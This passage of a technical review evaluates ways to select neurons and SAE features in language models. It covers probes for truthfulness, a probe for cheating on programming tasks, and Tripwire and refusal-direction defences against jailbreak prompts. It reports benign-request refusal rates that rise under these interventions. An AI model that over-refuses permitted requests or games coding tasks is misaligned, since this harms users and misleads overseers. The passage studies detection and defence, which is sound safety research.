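The most effective set was found by training a mask to reproduce the probe's score from a small number of features. Removing feature j changes that score by f_j(w·d_j), so a perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing. Only 3 of the 16 features in this set were among the 16 most aligned. Training the mask used no information about the model's answers, yet removing its features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. This is evidence against ranking features by alignment alone, but not against using probes to find units that the model uses. Ranking by alignment alone ignores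 differences in scale, much as ranking by raw coefficients does.

Sensitivity has a similar weakness. To a first approximation, removing a feature changes the model's preference by the feature's activation times its gradient. A ranking by gradient puts a feature with a gradient of 2 and an activation of 0.1 above one with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 4, even though removing the first has an effect of about 0.2 and removing the second has an effect of about 2. Ignoring the sign can also make a ranking misleading, because features that push in opposite directions can cancel. When Tiwari and colleagues removed progressively more of the features on both lists, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% when all 126 were removed.

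In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 features on both lists lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and about 74 of these 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. More answers flipped from "True" partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers were also more likely to flip (12% did, against 4% of "False" answers). An auditor who edited these features to make the model honest would instead have made its answers less accurate.

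Alignment with a dictionary column also differs from a fitted coefficient because it doesn't depend on a penalty or on correlations among the features. Tiwari and colleagues left out the logistic probe discussed earlier. They got their probe's vector by regressing the activations on the truth of the statements, which makes it closer to a pattern than to a filter. The study thus tests a ranking closely related to the coefficient ranking, in one model, at one layer, with one SAE.

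A second probe, which detects cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, couldn't be tested properly because the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing the top features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. Before testing SAE features, researchers should therefore check that the SAE has captured the signal the probe uses.

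### Two neurons behind a verdict

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true-or-false verdicts in the same Gemma model and three others, without instructing the models to deceive. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claim made, and replaced a neuron's activation on one statement with its activation on the other. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two neurons lowered the preference for the correct answer by 53% to 57%. In Gemma, the two neurons were in layers 28 and 33, so a study of layer 20 couldn't have found them.

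A swap removes a neuron's information and also supplies evidence for the opposite answer. If effects are proportional to the change in activation, making Gemma's two neurons neutral would lower the preference by about 27%, which is still a large effect for two neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. A scan of output weights for words such as "true" and "false" also found them. So a large difference in activation between classes can point to units that the model uses. But the scan also turned up many components associated with similar words, and only the interventions showed that these had no effect on the verdict or pushed against the correct answer.

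### Medical hallucinations

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for neurons that could be used to correct wrong answers to medical questions. They used four models, three of them trained on medical text, and four question datasets. A probe on one layer's neurons predicted wrong answers with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.86. Neurons with a high individual AUC made better probes than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and by about 300 neurons the random sets did as well.

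Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and stronger interventions didn't make correct answers more likely. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 16 combinations of model and question collection showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons.

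Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that hallucination is readable from the neurons but not controllable through them. The first half of that conclusion needs a qualification. They trained the main probe on all four collections together, and the models' error rates varied enormously between collections. Meditron, for example, got 74% of the questions in MedQA wrong but only 5% of those in one of the PubMedQA collections. A probe can therefore score well just by recognising the type of question. The paper's counts of wrong answers let us calculate how well that would work:

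| Model | Probe | 500 random neurons | Knowing only the collection | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe did hardly better than a prediction based only on which collection a question came from. This may be why random neurons did so well, since the type of question probably affects a large part of the layer. It would also help explain why the interventions failed, because changing neurons that respond to exam questions would not obviously correct the answers.

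Llama-3.1-8B provides a better test because its probe had an AUC of 0.79 within MedQA alone, and the held-out fifth of MedQA would contain about 600 wrong answers, enough to detect a moderate effect. Targeted interventions still had no significant advantage there. Several of the other comparisons had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could easily have missed a real effect.

The study changed neurons in only one layer. It describes these as the neurons with the highest contribution scores, but it ranked neurons for detection by AUC. If the two rankings picked different neurons, the experiment is weaker evidence on whether changing the most predictive neurons is an effective way to change the model's behavior.

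### Refusal neurons without coefficients

Zhao and colleagues developed Tripwire as a defence against prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They reject probe coefficients because the data can't determine them when neurons outnumber prompts, so a neuron with a large coefficient may be only correlated with harmfulness. A probe also doesn't distinguish neurons specific to safety from neurons that the model needs for everything.

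Tripwire replaces the probe with a test of each neuron by itself:

1. Record every neuron's activation on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 exam questions.
2. Keep neurons whose average is higher on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions.
3. Test whether each difference in averages is significant, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. With m neurons, this means sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, finding the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and keeping every neuron up to that point.
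4. Discard neurons that also respond to exam questions. If μ_h, μ_s and μ_u are a neuron's averages on harmful requests, ordinary instructions and exam questions, the neuron must have (μ_u − μ_s)/(μ_h − μ_s) of at most 0.5.
5. Rank the rest by AUC and keep a fixed number.

For example, a neuron that averages 1.0 on harmful requests, 0.2 on ordinary instructions and 0.7 on exam questions has a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, and fails the fourth step.

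The statistical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A false discovery here is a neuron whose average doesn't really differ between harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and Zhao and colleagues observe that almost every neuron differs. The significance test therefore excludes very few neurons, and the exam filter and the AUC ranking do most of the selection. The guarantee also doesn't exclude neurons that respond to punctuation or some other accidental difference between the prompts, or neurons that the model doesn't use to refuse.

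For every input, the intervention holds the selected neurons at their average value on harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues compared the neurons they selected with neurons selected using logistic probes at two thresholds. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that still produced harmful content, a helpfulness score out of 10, and the share of benign requests that the model refused. Without intervention, the helpfulness scores were 4.94, 6.60 and 7.40, and the models refused no benign requests.

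| Model | Selection | Neurons | Harmful answers | Helpfulness | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Probe, strict | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| | Probe, loose | 7,568 | 2.9% | 3.82 | 18.8% |
| | Tripwire, small | 1,001 | 6.3% | 4.70 | 2.0% |
| | Tripwire, large | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe, strict | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| | Probe, loose | 17,234 | 0.1% | 3.15 | 22.5% |
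| | Tripwire, small | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
| | Tripwire, large | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe, strict | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| | Probe, loose | 15,808 | 0.2% | 3.88 | 62.5% |
| | Tripwire, small | 1,000 | 5.3% | 7.02 | 8.0% |
| | Tripwire, large | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

Tripwire's small neuron sets preserved the most helpfulness and caused the fewest benign refusals in every model. But the probe-based sets were between 3.6 and 17 times as large, and fixing more neurons disturbs a model more. Zhao and colleagues say that a probe needs three to five times as many neurons for comparable safety. They did not show this, which would have required raising the probe's threshold until it selected about 1,000 neurons.

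The sets closest in size are Tripwire's large set and the strict probe's set in Llama-2, and helpfulness was almost equal with the two. With Tripwire's set, the model gave fewer harmful answers but refused 15.0% of benign requests, against 8.8% with the probe's set. The difference could reflect another setting of the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal rather than a better choice of neurons. Llama-3.1 also refused more benign requests with Tripwire's large set than with the loose probe's set. But the study counted refusals by keyword, and the model with the loose probe's set was so badly damaged that it may not have written many recognisable refusals.

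Tripwire works much better as a complete defence, in which a detector turns on the intervention only for requests it classifies as harmful. With the larger sets, the loss of helpfulness in the three models above was then at most 5.3%. Much of the improvement comes from the detector, which is itself a logistic regression on the selected neurons.

### Ranking neurons by what they write

Coefficients, AUCs and mean differences all describe a neuron's activation. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, rank neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts in which a single word determines whether the request is harmful. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the model's responses and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a *refusal direction* d. A neuron's score is the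 average of

a_j(c_j·d)

over the responses to harmful requests, where a_j is the neuron's activation and c_j is the column through which it writes to the stream. A neuron with a constant activation of 2 and a product c_j·d of 0.3 scores 0.6. A neuron with an activation of 5 that writes at right angles to d scores zero.

This score avoids several faults of coefficients. It doesn't change if a neuron's activation is multiplied by a constant and its output column is divided by the same constant. Copies of a neuron don't have to split a score between them, and no regularization penalty affects the ranking. A suppressor that writes nothing along d scores zero, however useful it is to a probe.

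The score leaves out the effect a neuron has by activating later neurons. It also doesn't subtract what the neuron writes on harmless requests, so a neuron that pushes toward refusal on every text can rank high, much like unit C in the three-unit model at the start.

In six models, removing the highest-scoring neurons weakened the refusal signal in the attention heads that produce refusals, while removing the same number of random neurons hardly affected it. Chu and colleagues also multiplied the output of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5, which raised the average share of safe responses to one type of adversarial prompt from 42% to 72%. These results are good evidence that the neurons as a group influence refusal. They don't show that the score is better than a coefficient ranking at finding such neurons, because the main experiments compare the selected neurons only with random ones.

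Chu and colleagues' final method also strengthens attention heads, but with it, five of the six models refused more benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Refusal rates rose by 6.5 to 16.7 points in those five models, including from 32% to 48% in Mistral, though the paper calls the changes marginal.

The ranking was fairly stable. Repeating it on random selections of 80% of the prompt pairs gave lists of neurons with an average Jaccard overlap between 0.72 and 0.91, depending on the model. Any two selections share about four fifths of their pairs, so new prompts would probably give less overlap.

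Work on steering with SAE features also supports choosing features by their effect on outputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores each feature by how well its effect on the model's output matches the words it should promote. In two Gemma models, discarding low-scoring features made steering more successful than discarding random ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting features only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour was suboptimal across several tasks. It also found that features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, which is a more favourable result for alignment with a probe than the one in Gemma.

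Probes may miss some effective interventions altogether. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used vectors that make a model perform a given task. When the task was naming an object's colour, the vectors worked on 48% to 90% of examples in most of six models, yet no decoder could read information about that task from the residual stream. A nonlinear probe seemed to succeed, but it did equally well or better on a control task with random labels. An auditor who looks only at units with large coefficients would never try such a vector.

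### What removal can miss

If removing a top-ranked unit changes nothing, another component may have compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help produce "Mary". Removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three and the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

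Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measure the effect of removing each component before and after taking out the main heads, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The approach requires knowing a set of main components in advance, and these tests used attention heads, not neurons.

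Ahmad and colleagues explain such compensation differently. They found components, which they call *counterweights*, that already oppose the main neurons in the unaltered model. When the main signal weakens, the opposition weakens too, so the behaviour partly survives even though no new component has become active. A counterweight could separate true from false statements well and get a large coefficient, yet removing it would strengthen the correct answer.

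They also show that setting a unit to zero isn't the same as deleting its information. For a pair of statements on which a neuron's activations are a and a′, with midpoint m, setting the activation to v on the first statement amounts to a dose of

λ = (v − m) / ((a − a′)/2).

The unaltered value has λ = 1, a swap has λ = −1, and the midpoint has λ = 0, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements. If the neuron is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2, and zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives λ = −2. Its value is then further in the "false" direction than it is on the false statement. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8 instead, zeroing gives λ = −10. The effect of most counterweights was roughly linear in λ between −1 and 1, but levelled off below −1. Removing features that are active on true statements could likewise make every statement look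 falser, which fits the flips toward "False" in the experiment on Gemma's truth features.

Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another text avoids extreme values but can still create an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's natural activations on two units fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each value is natural on its own. Tripwire does something similar on a larger scale when it fixes thousands of neurons at their averages at once.

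An unnatural state created by an intervention is harmless if later layers ignore how it differs from natural ones. But it can also activate pathways that the model never uses on real text and produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with three common intervention methods, but stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) has begun to test ways of spotting misleading interventions by adding to real models hidden pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts.

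### Controls for a fair test

Random units are a fair control only if they are about as active as the selected ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) matched its random SAE features to the selected ones by how often and how strongly they activated, and repeated the comparison 20 times. On one task, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched controls left it at 93.6% on average. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also compared selected and control features within each quarter of the range of activation strength, and the selected features did more damage even in the weakest quarter. Neither the experiment on Gemma's truth features nor the one on refusal neurons reports matching its random units this way.

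Even a well-matched control doesn't rule out general damage, because the selected units may be important for everything the model does. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" and that its next-word probabilities changed little. These results are reassuring for that task but don't cover others. Tripwire's helpfulness measurements are more useful here, and they show that intervening on sets of neurons with similar effects on safety can reduce helpfulness by very different amounts.

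The most useful control for an auditor deciding whether to trust coefficients would be an equal number of units from a rival ranking. The experimenter would change both sets by the same total amount, use natural values where possible, and test directly whether their effects differ. If neither set had an effect, removing both together would help show whether each had been compensating for the other. None of these studies makes this comparison between a fitted probe's top units and the units with the largest mean differences.
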